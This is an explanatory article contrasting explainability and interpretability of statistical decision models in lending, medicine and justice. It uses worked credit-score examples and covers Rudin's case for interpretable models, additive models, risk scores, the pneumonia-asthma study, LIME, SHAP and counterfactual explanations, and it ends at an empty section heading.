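# Explainability versus interpretability of AI decisions in healthcare, credit, immigration, border control and criminal justice

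## Explaining a decision and understanding the system that made it

Banks, hospitals, immigration authorities and courts use statistical models to score people, and sometimes to decide about them. These models take in facts about a person and return an output, such as a probability of default, a likely diagnosis or a risk category. The person concerned and the official who acts on the output often want to know what led to it. Explainability is the capacity to give understandable reasons for a particular output, whether or not anyone can understand the system itself. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand the process that generates the outputs. A system can have one without much of the other, and a large part of the debate over AI in high-stakes decisions is about which to demand.

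### A refused loan

Suppose a lender uses a very simple model in which every applicant starts at 50 points. The lender adds 3 points for each year of credit history, then subtracts 15 for each recent missed payment and 1 for each percentage point of available credit in use above 30%. It approves anyone who reaches 60. An applicant with 6 years of history, one missed payment and 45% of their credit in use scores 50 + 18 − 15 − 15 = 38, so the lender refuses the application.

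Suppose the lender then sends a letter citing a recent missed payment and high credit use. Both are true reasons for the refusal, and the applicant can act on them, for instance by checking whether the missed payment happened. But the letter leaves out how much each reason counted. An applicant who had the missed payment removed as a clerical error might reasonably expect to get the loan, but the lender would refuse again.

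| Change to the application | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | Refused |
| Missed payment struck off | 53 | Refused |
| Credit use cut to 30% | 53 | Refused |
| Missed payment struck off, credit use cut to 38% | 60 | Approved |
| Missed payment struck off, credit use cut to 30% | 68 | Approved |

Anyone who has the whole rule can work out this table in a minute, and can also find a route that the letter leaves out. The letter's two reasons do not include length of history, because it added points. But an applicant who cuts credit use to 30% and waits three years reaches 62, even with the missed payment still on file.

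Similarly, an employee of the lender who has only the letter can do little more than repeat the two reasons to a caller. If the employee has the rule, they can recompute the score when a new document arrives and tell the caller that a pay rise will make no difference, since income is not in the rule.

The difference between having the letters and having the rule is even greater for an auditor. The letters show which reasons come up often, and after reading enough of them an auditor might suspect that the lender refuses everyone with three years of credit history or less, however well they have managed their money. An auditor who has the rule can calculate this. A person with no missed payments and low credit use scores 50 plus 3 for each year of history, so three years gives 59, which is too low to be approved. This will exclude many young people and recent immigrants.

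Nobody can tell from the rule "minus 15" whether missed payments predicted default in the lender's data or the number was chosen arbitrarily. Whether 15 is a defensible penalty is a separate question of justification. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, illustrates the first gap with Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that look very different when plotted but produce almost the same fitted line. A person who has only the line cannot tell which data set produced it. Leblanc also points out that a readable model with no sensitive characteristic among its inputs may still be unfair, because harmless-looking inputs can carry the same information. An auditor needs statistics on outcomes to detect this unfairness. Leblanc concludes that interpretability and explainability complement each other, and that it is a mistake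 to replace one with the other.

Scores of this kind are in use. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that FICO, the US credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, and that FICO cites interpretability as a reason. Machine learning can also produce the points table directly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reprints a score for the risk of reoffending with five terms, all about prior arrests and age at release, each worth 1 point or −1. Totals run from −1, for a risk of 11.9%, to 4, for a risk of 95.3%. An algorithm chose both the terms and the points from data. The model is interpretable in the strict sense because its makers built it so that people can follow the whole calculation.

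### Two kinds of black box

Interpretable models are usually contrasted with black boxes. Rudin counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or if it is proprietary, meaning that its owner keeps the workings secret. The toy credit score would be a black box if the lender refused to publish it. A neural network with millions of parameters remains a black box even after its developer publishes every parameter, because it is still too complicated to comprehend.

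Disclosing a model ends its secrecy but doesn't make it less complex. Outsiders can still see which inputs a complicated but open model uses and can probe it, whereas they may not even be able to submit test cases to a secret one. Secrecy and complexity also reinforce each other. Anyone who could send made-up applications to the toy lender and see the scores would work out the rule in about a dozen tries. An owner who wants to protect a simple model therefore has an incentive to complicate it, as Rudin observes.

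A draft of *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, gave each sense its own name. It called a system a "closed box" if a program can obtain only its outputs, and an "opaque box" if its structure does not hold its decision process in an intelligible form. ISO/IEC adds that access alone does not make a system intelligible, since a decision process held in millions of parameters is not usually intelligible.

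### One decision or the whole model

The refusal letter explains one decision, which the technical literature calls a "local" explanation. An account of the rule is "global" because it covers every decision the lender will make. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point out that an interpretable model provides both, since a person who has the model can run any case through it and see why it produced that result. Working out the rule from a few letters is difficult or impossible.

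When nobody can read the model, a developer can still use a separate method to produce an after-the-fact explanation once the model is built, often by changing the inputs slightly and observing the output. The explanation may be a feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the decision, or a counterfactual, which states what changes would have altered the decision.

Interpretable models can also give short explanations of single decisions. Rudin describes a lending model that refuses anyone who meets any one of many conditions, such as a short credit history together with a bad past account, at least four bad accounts, or a recent delinquency together with a high share of delinquent accounts. The list might run to hundreds of lines, which no applicant would want to read. But the lender can give an applicant who meets one condition that single line, and it is a complete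 and true reason for the refusal, whatever the rest of the model contains. The lender takes this reason directly from the model, whereas an after-the-fact method would have to reconstruct it from outside.

### True explanations and convincing ones

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what drove the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) illustrates the difference with a text generator trained on explanations people have written. If the lender trained such a program on its loan officers' old letters, the program would write fluent, sensible letters about missed payments and credit use, but nothing in its training would tie those letters to what the scoring model had computed.

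An explanation can also be faithful but sound absurd. If a software fault made a lender's model deduct points for surnames typed in lower case, a letter giving that reason would be especially useful because it would reveal the fault.

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with the correctness of the decision and with agreement in outputs. If the missed payment never happened, a letter citing it is still faithful, because the model did deduct the 15 points. The letter accurately describes a wrong decision, which is what the applicant needs to get it corrected. Phillips and colleagues draw the same line between "explanation accuracy" and "decision accuracy". An explanation can also match a model's outputs without being faithful. A rule of "refuse applicants under 22" might reproduce most of the toy lender's refusals, since young people have short histories, but the score does not use age. Rudin objects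 to many after-the-fact explanations on similar grounds, because a second model can match the first model's predictions almost perfectly while relying on quite different inputs.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. That seems right for refused applicants, who tend not to challenge a bad explanation if it sounds good. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, which makes its pursuit an ethical issue. A lender, for example, has an interest in applicants accepting the reasons in its refusal letters.

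### How much of a model a person can follow

"Understanding the process" is itself vague, and Lipton breaks it into three kinds of transparency.

The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. The toy score meets this standard because its whole computation fits on one line. Size matters more here than the type of model. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. A points score with 400 inputs would be far beyond that, even though each step is still addition. Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable, and argues that a large enough version of any of them could be less transparent than a compact neural network. A decision tree, which sorts cases through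 a series of yes-or-no questions, may have thousands of branches while any one applicant passes through only a dozen, so a person could easily follow their own case without understanding the whole tree.

Decomposability is a weaker requirement. Each input, parameter and calculation must have an intuitive meaning, even if nobody can hold them all in mind together. A rule that deducts fifteen points per missed payment meets this requirement, but a weight on "variable 212", itself a blend of forty others, does not. Lipton warns against relying too much on weights that seem to make sense. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency, presumably because the people most at risk are also the most likely to get the vaccine. A reader who saw only the positive weight might wrongly conclude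 that vaccines cause flu.

The last kind, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training settles on a single best solution, even on new data. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks. This property is of little use to a refused applicant, but it is fairly useful to a lender that retrains its model every month and wants to know whether it will work as expected.

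Lipton adds that humans have none of these three properties. A loan officer can explain a refusal after the fact, but nobody can inspect the brain process that produced it.

All three are matters of degree and depend on who is judging the model. Leblanc treats interpretability as one person's judgment about a particular model, so two competent people can disagree about the same one. The meanings of Lipton's labels have also changed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its models under the same three headings, but it uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that the mathematics from input to output is open to scrutiny, whereas Lipton's term concerned training.

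### Rival uses of the two words

The definitions at the start follow Rudin and much of the machine learning literature. For example, *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) defines interpretability as how well a human can understand a model's internal mechanics, and explainability as the ability to give a reason for a specific output after the fact.

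NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) uses the terms in close to the reverse way. Explainability concerns "how" a system made a decision, and interpretability concerns "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. The psychology behind this distinction comes from Broniatowski's *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which uses the example of a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic. For the loan, NIST's explanation would be the sum 50 + 18 − 15 − 15 = 38, and its interpretation would be something like "your recent record makes you look overstretched, so bring your borrowing down". In Rudin's terms, the sum belongs with interpretability and the plain-language message with explainability.

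Broniatowski's definitions do not exactly reverse Rudin's, because he requires an interpretation to connect with the user's goals and the system's purpose, and Rudin does not. NIST's publications are also inconsistent with each other. Phillips and colleagues, including Broniatowski, write of "self-interpretable" models in nearly Rudin's sense. The definitions may also change, because NIST is revising the document that contains them, its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), under the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. However, the changes listed in the plan concern misinformation, diversity and climate change.

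Other people see no difference between the words, or none worth keeping. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of the 15 people interviewed from industry and academia considered the terms interchangeable. ISO/IEC acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and puts everything under "explainability", which it defines as the property that lets a given audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. *Clarifying Model Transparency* (2025) finds no universally endorsed definition of either word and ties interpretability to "how" a model functions, whereas NIST uses "how" for explainability. In October 2026, Zhong still described the usage as inconsistent in *GFGE*, and traced the differences to the intuitions of separate disciplines.

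This can cause practical problems. A hospital that asks a supplier for an "interpretable" system, using the word as Rudin does, expects something like the points table. A supplier using the NIST definitions could in good faith supply a neural network with a well-written sentence about what each output means for the patient.

Rudin's usage is better for high-stakes decisions, partly because most of the technical dispute about them already uses it, and partly because it distinguishes the letter explaining a decision from the rule that produced it. It needs one adjustment, because Rudin reserves "explainable" machine learning for cases where a second model explains a black box, whereas explainability in the wider sense also includes reasons taken directly from a readable model, like the single line from the long lending rule. A law or standard may use either word for either thing, so the way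 to tell which it means is to look at what it requires the decision maker to provide, and to whom.

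## The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She would make this a legal duty for certain decisions, so a company that sold a black box would be held accountable if someone produced an interpretable model that performed as well. She also proposes a weaker rule requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurately interpretable methods perform on the same task. The seller would then have to try those methods, and the buyer could see how much accuracy the black box adds.

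Neither rule requires anyone to accept worse predictions. How widely the rules apply depends on how often a good interpretable model exists, which researchers disagree about. Rudin, who has worked on healthcare, criminal justice, power grids and finance, reports never having found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box.

### Why a separate explanation falls short

Rudin argues against relying on a black box with an after-the-fact explanation when an interpretable model predicts equally well. Her main reason is that the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it reproduced the black box's calculation in every case, in a form people could follow, it would itself be an interpretable model, and a lender could use it instead of the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box for 90% of applicants is wrong for the other 10%, and an applicant cannot tell which group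 they are in.

This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the whole model. A narrower statement about a black box, such as "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt," can be exactly true, and anyone with access to the model can check it by rerunning the application with the lower debt. But that statement leaves out nearly everything else about the model, including other routes to approval that might be easier for the applicant. An interpretable model's calculation is itself the explanation, so nothing is left out.

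Decision makers also have information that the model lacks. A judge may know that a crime was much worse than the charge suggests. The judge should raise the risk estimate if the score leaves out the seriousness of the crime, but doing so would count it twice if the score already includes it. Rudin notes that COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and suspects that many judges are unaware of this. Publishing the list of inputs would solve part of the problem, but the judge also needs to know how much each input counted to decide how far to adjust the estimate.

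Models with few inputs also reduce clerical errors. COMPAS takes more than 130 entries. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 5% of forms with five entries.

### Additive models

The toy lender adds 3 points for each year of credit history, whether it is the first year or the thirtieth. A generalised additive model drops this restriction and gives each input its own curve:

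log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + optional pair terms such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the outcome. β₀ is a baseline, and each f converts an input into a positive or negative contribution. A pair term allows the effect of one input to depend on another, for instance if cancer adds more risk for young patients than for old ones. If the terms add up to s, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

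Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), built a model of this kind for the risk of dying from pneumonia. Its baseline is about −2.2, or a 10% chance of death. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. A patient with both and no other contributions has a total of about −0.85, or a 30% chance of dying. Being 40 subtracts 0.27, so a 40-year-old with no other contributions has about an 8% chance. The contributions are the complete reason for each prediction because the model only adds them up. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) makes this a formal requirement, which it calls functional transparency. It requires the prediction to be a sum of functions that each take one or two inputs.

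Statisticians have often fitted the curves with splines, which are smooth and can miss abrupt changes. The explainable boosting machine, which Microsoft researchers introduced in *InterpretML* (2019), builds each curve from thousands of small corrections. Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, describe the steps:

1. The program divides each input into bins with roughly equal numbers of people and sets every curve to zero.
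2. It takes one input, say age, and grows a very small decision tree that uses only age to predict the model's remaining errors.
3. It multiplies the tree's output by a small learning rate, such as 0.01, and adds the result to the age curve. If the remaining error for patients over 85 averages 0.2, that part of the curve rises by 0.002.
4. It recalculates the errors, moves to the next input, and returns to the first after reaching the last.

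Training can take up to ten thousand iterations, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025). Each step is so small that the order of the inputs hardly matters. Since each tree uses only one input, all the trees for an input such as age can be combined into a single lookup table that anyone can plot. To add pairs of inputs, Caruana and colleagues first finished the single-input curves, then ranked every possible pair by how well it accounted for the remaining errors and kept the best few.

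### Sparse scores

A points score is even simpler, with a few inputs and whole-number points. People have written such scores by hand since at least 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners for parole. Doctors still use many of them. To learn one from data, Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, search for the whole-number points that minimise

average prediction loss + λ × number of inputs used

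The loss penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. λ is the penalty for each extra input, so the search includes an input only if it lowers the loss by at least λ. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is a simpler method, but it can seriously distort the model. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. After rounding, the strongest input counts no more than the third, and half the inputs drop out.

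Ustun and Rudin's method searches the whole-number scores directly and can prove that no better score exists within the limits. If a hospital asks for five inputs and gets a poor score, it then knows that the five-input limit is the cause, not the algorithm. But the method is slow, and on a set of court records it failed to finish within 15 minutes for any score with more than two inputs.

Liu and colleagues give up the proof and finish in minutes. They set a hard limit on the number of inputs and build good combinations one input at a time. Then they swap inputs in and out to collect alternatives that do almost as well. Finally, they multiply the weights by various factors before rounding, which preserves more of the differences between them. For example, multiplying the weights above by 3 gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0 after rounding.

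Two of their scores estimate the chance that a breast lesion is malignant in patients referred for biopsy:

| Feature | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 | not used |
| Irregular shape | 4 | 4 |
| Circumscribed (well-defined) margin | −5 | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 | 2 |
| Age 45 or over | not used | 1 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 | 3 |

With score A, a 65-year-old with an oval, well-defined lesion gets −2 − 5 + 3 = −4 points, which means a 13.8% risk. A doctor who knows that the patient's mother had breast cancer can see that the score does not include family history, and can allow for it.

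The two scores rank patients about equally well, and Rudin sees such near-ties as a reason for optimism. She argues that when the data allow many different models of similar accuracy, a group she calls a Rashomon set, at least one is likely to be readable. *Falling Trees* (2026) cites proofs that simpler competitive models exist for noisy tabular data. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a much faster way to list nearly all the near-best small decision trees, so that experts can choose among them.

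The choice between the two scores matters to individuals, however. A 50-year-old with an oval lesion whose margin is neither well-defined nor spiky has an estimated risk of 22.8% on score A and 34.6% on score B. Readers can see exactly how each score produces its estimate, but that doesn't establish that the reasons behind it are right.

Points and curves suit tables of facts better than images, because a single pixel means little. For images, Rudin describes neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples, such as the head of a typical sparrow, and add up the similarities to classify it. These comparisons are part of the calculation rather than an explanation added afterwards, although the network that measures similarity remains complicated.

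### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one data set, neural networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, but the team still judged the networks too risky to use on patients.

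The reason came from a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying among pneumonia patients. This was true of the records because hospitals had usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than others. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent them home, where their risk was much higher.

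The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to fix it, for instance by retraining without the asthma input, but they worried about similar patterns they hadn't found. Perhaps pregnant women had also received more intensive care, and a network would recommend sending them home. So the team chose logistic regression, where anyone could see the asthma weight and change it.

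Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets two decades later. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and recorded 46 facts about each, including age, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. They trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also trained models on a newer, much larger data set to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

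| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The comparison omits neural networks, which beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia data in the 1990s. That margin would put them at roughly 0.86, level with the best additive model.

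That model had 46 curves for single variables and 10 terms for pairs of variables, and its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues say this could be repaired by deleting the term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Because they had centred each term on zero, deleting one doesn't push predictions up or down overall. In the other curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, two suspicious patterns that the original project had missed. The heart-rate curve revealed that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, meaning that it was normal or that nobody had measured it.

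An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the asthma problem. The test patients came from the same records, so the asthmatics among them had also received intensive care and survived more often. The dangerous pattern made the model more accurate on the test, and correcting it would probably lower the measured AUC slightly.

This is the best evidence for Rudin's position, but it depends on what doctors already knew. They recognised the asthma rule as wrong because they knew that asthma is dangerous. They might have mistaken an equally false pattern about an obscure blood test for a discovery. Nor can doctors tell from the records how far to raise the curve, because the records contain little information about asthmatics who went without intensive care. Deleting the term still understates the risk, because it treats asthma as irrelevant.

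Developers can use the same visibility to reduce the influence of inputs that shouldn't count. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) tuned an explainable boosting machine that predicts income, penalising differences between groups in how often it predicted a high income. Sex fell from the fourth most important input to the tenth, while AUC fell only from 0.929 to 0.928. But inputs such as marital status may still stand in for sex.

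### Misreading and size

Readers can follow a formula correctly and still mistake a correlation for a cause, as in Lipton's flu example. Caruana and colleagues give the same warning about their own curves. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, identifies the related mistake of changing one input on paper and holding the others fixed when in reality they would change too. He proposes combining additive models with a diagram of what causes what, though nobody can fully confirm that such a diagram is correct.

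Some details of a curve may also be noise. The pneumonia curve jumps at ages 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether the second jump was real. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate the uncertainty in such curves without retraining the model many times.

People also make simple reading errors. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 25 people, from novices to experts, were taught to read the plots of a variant of the additive model and then answered 83% of the warm-up questions correctly. A refused applicant with no instructions would probably do worse. Explanations of black boxes have these problems too, but a better-informed reader can use an interpretable model's formula to correct the mistake.

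Size is a more serious objection. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) cautions that these models may be less interpretable than their simple form suggests. The readmission model, for example, has 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues argue that it is still intelligible because they can sort the terms by their effect on a given patient, and they show the top six for a patient with a 93% chance of readmission. Those six add about 1.5 to the log-odds, but going from the average patient's 9% to 93% takes an increase of about 5, so more than two-thirds of the increase comes from terms that the list leaves out. Long rule lists, such as the lending rule with hundreds of lines, are similarly difficult for an auditor who needs to understand the whole model.

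A smaller model is often the best answer. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) cut a loan-default formula from 42 inputs, all multiplied together, to about seven. Its score on a measure suited to rare outcomes went from 0.886 to 0.885, where guessing would score about 0.10. They tested the short formula itself, whereas earlier work on this type of model displayed a shortened formula but reported the accuracy of the full one. That earlier practice brings back the problem Rudin wants to avoid, because the formula people read is not the one that makes the predictions.

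The score fell to 0.329 when Lumadjeng and colleagues went further and replaced the actual values with yes-or-no conditions worth whole-number points. They split most inputs at the median and didn't look for better cut-offs, so the result reflects a crude conversion and doesn't show the best that points can do. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026), risk scores optimised from the start performed about as well as logistic regression. *FlagGAM* (2026) builds additive models from cut-offs that an algorithm finds in the data.

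Lumadjeng and colleagues also surveyed 36 people, who found all the simplified versions easier to understand than the formula. Those who worked in finance or risk mostly preferred a rule in words, while AI researchers mostly preferred points, so a lender may need to present the same model in more than one way.

### Gaming and trade secrets

Lenders and public agencies often object that people will game a model they can read. Rudin replies that a model open to gaming was probably badly designed. If a credit score measures the right things, people can raise it only by becoming better borrowers, and publishing it should encourage them to do so.

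This argument is persuasive for inputs such as missed payments, but much less so for fraud. One scorecard by Lumadjeng and colleagues gives 5 points for an internet address that many accounts share, 2 for a shared device, and 1 each for the customer's sex and a low purchase value. It flags a transaction at 8 points out of 9. A fraudster who read the scorecard could switch to an unshared address and never score more than 4. The address is useful only while fraudsters don't know that it counts, and no obvious redesign would change that.

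Rudin takes the loss of commercial value more seriously and thinks only policy can address it. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income once customers can calculate the predictions themselves. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model and releasing it to the public, which might appeal to universities and charities. She also accepts that an overly broad rule against black boxes could keep companies out of fields where machine learning might do good. But she argues that secrecy also does harm, because companies can profit from a model without necessarily being held responsible for its individual mistakes. One of her examples is BreezoMeter, whose proprietary model rated the air as good during the 2018 California wildfires when it was dangerously bad.

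Both objections are to publishing the model, but an interpretable model can be kept private. A lender could show the full model to its staff and regulator and give each refused applicant only the true reason for their own refusal. A competitor who collected enough of these reasons could start to reconstruct the model. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) proposes a method called FaithfulDefense to reduce this risk. The arrangement would protect the lender's investment and still let a regulator find a rule like the asthma one, but applicants still couldn't work out what would get them approved.

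## The case for explaining a complex model after the fact

Defenders of after-the-fact explanation point out that organisations already use complex models, and that on some tasks nobody has found a simple model that performs as well. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, agrees with Rudin that an interpretable model is the better choice wherever it predicts about as well as a complex one. But many developers think neural networks have a significant advantage in tasks such as image recognition. A hospital with a network that reads X-rays well can use it with explanations, use it without them, or replace it with a less accurate interpretable model, and defenders think the first option is often best.

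Defenders of post-hoc explanations think that most people need the main reasons for a decision and have little use for the mechanism. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match the process behind the experts' judgments. In their view, an explanation of a medical model is worth having if it helps a doctor predict how the model will respond to a different patient, notice its mistakes or defend a decision that relied on it. They don't expect explanations to solve the whole problem, so they would add information about who built the system, what data went into it and how reliable it is.

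*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argues that an explanation should help the people affected understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result next time, and that none of this requires revealing how the model works. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that an income of £45,000 would have brought an offer. Whether such a counterfactual gives enough grounds to contest a decision is disputed.

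### Two inputs that interact

The main methods are easiest to compare on one small example. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 25%, and its model gives these estimates for four applicants who are otherwise identical:

| Applicant | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither problem (the reference applicant) | 10% |
| Missed payment only | 20% |
| High credit use only | 15% |
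| Both | 40% |

An applicant with both a missed payment and high credit use is 30 points above the reference. A missed payment alone adds 10 points and high credit use alone adds 5. The other 15 points arise only when the two occur together.

### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", approximates a complicated model near one case with a simple model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps:

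1. The program describes the case in terms that people can follow, such as the words in a text or the patches of an image.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies of the case, each with some of these features removed.
3. It runs the black box on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a linear model to the outputs, using only a few features, and reports the size of each feature's effect.

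In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of features that the copy keeps, and πₓ(z) is the copy's weight. Ω penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any g with more than a set number of features, which caps the length of the explanation.

The loan example has only four possible copies. Suppose the weight halves with each change, so the original application has a weight of 1, an application with one problem removed has ½, and the reference applicant has ¼. The best linear model then assigns 20 points to the missed payment and 15 to high credit use. It estimates the applicant's own risk at 38.3%, close to the black box's output of 40%, but it estimates the reference applicant's risk at 3.3%, compared with the black box's 10%. If all four cases had equal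 weight, the model would assign 17.5 and 12.5 points instead, so whoever sets the weights has some influence over the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME could expose a bad model. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor in its predictions. After they saw LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. In another test, people with no machine learning training looked at the words that LIME highlighted in a text classifier and marked irrelevant ones for deletion. After three rounds, each taking under four minutes, the resulting classifier worked much better on new web pages.

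These are good results for debugging, where a developer who suspects that a model relies on snow can test it on more photographs. A refused applicant usually can't run such a test. Ribeiro and colleagues also checked LIME against models simple enough to read, and it recovered over 90% of the features those models used. That is encouraging, but people mostly need LIME for models they can't check this way.

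### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a formula for dividing a group's winnings among its members. SHAP, a method from 2017, applies this formula to a model's inputs. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SHAP and LIME are still the most widely used explanation methods.

To calculate the shares, start from the reference applicant and switch the inputs one at a time to the real applicant's values. The effect of each switch may depend on which inputs came before it, so Shapley's formula averages over every possible order:

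φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

φⱼ is the share of input j, and d is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, including the empty group. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

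Two inputs can be added in only two orders. Adding the missed payment first raises the risk from 10% to 20%, and adding it second raises the risk from 15% to 40%, so its share is the average of 10 and 25 points, which is 17.5. High credit use adds 5 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is 12.5. The two shares add up to 30 points, the whole difference from the reference applicant.

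SHAP normally uses the average prediction for many people as its baseline, instead of the prediction for one reference applicant. The number of possible groups of inputs doubles with each extra input and passes a million at 20 inputs, so the software usually works from a sample of the groups. Rawal and colleagues put the default at 500 model runs per SHAP explanation and 5,000 per LIME explanation. Running a credit-scoring model that many times takes little computing, but it is expensive to do so with a large language model whose owner charges for every query.

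### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual search finds a small change to the inputs that would change the decision. Wachter and colleagues look for an altered applicant x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real applicant, y′ is the score needed for approval and d is the distance between the two applicants. The program starts from random values of x′ and adjusts them step by step. It keeps increasing λ, which makes missing the target more costly, until the score is close enough to y′. Different starting points can lead to different answers, and the lender can offer several of them. This is useful because the smallest change may be one that the applicant can't make.

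For the distance they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how far people typically are from the median on input k. If that figure is £10,000 for income, a rise of £5,000 adds 0.5 to the distance. The formula tends to favour answers that change only a few inputs, which are easier to explain and act on.

The choice of distance measure strongly affects the result. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They took a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, and searched for a change that would lower the prediction to the average. With ordinary squared distance, the search returned an impossible grade average of −1.6. When they adjusted for how much each input varies, it returned a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

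The searches also showed that the network would have predicted better grades for Black students if their records had listed them as white. But a search that left race unchanged wouldn't have proved that the network ignored race, because each counterfactual covers only some of the facts on which a decision depends. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, add that a search can also be wrong because it changes one input but not the others that would change with it.

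In the loan example, the search finds two changes that would each lead to approval. Without the missed payment, the risk would be 15%, and with low credit use it would be 20%.

### Shares and remedies

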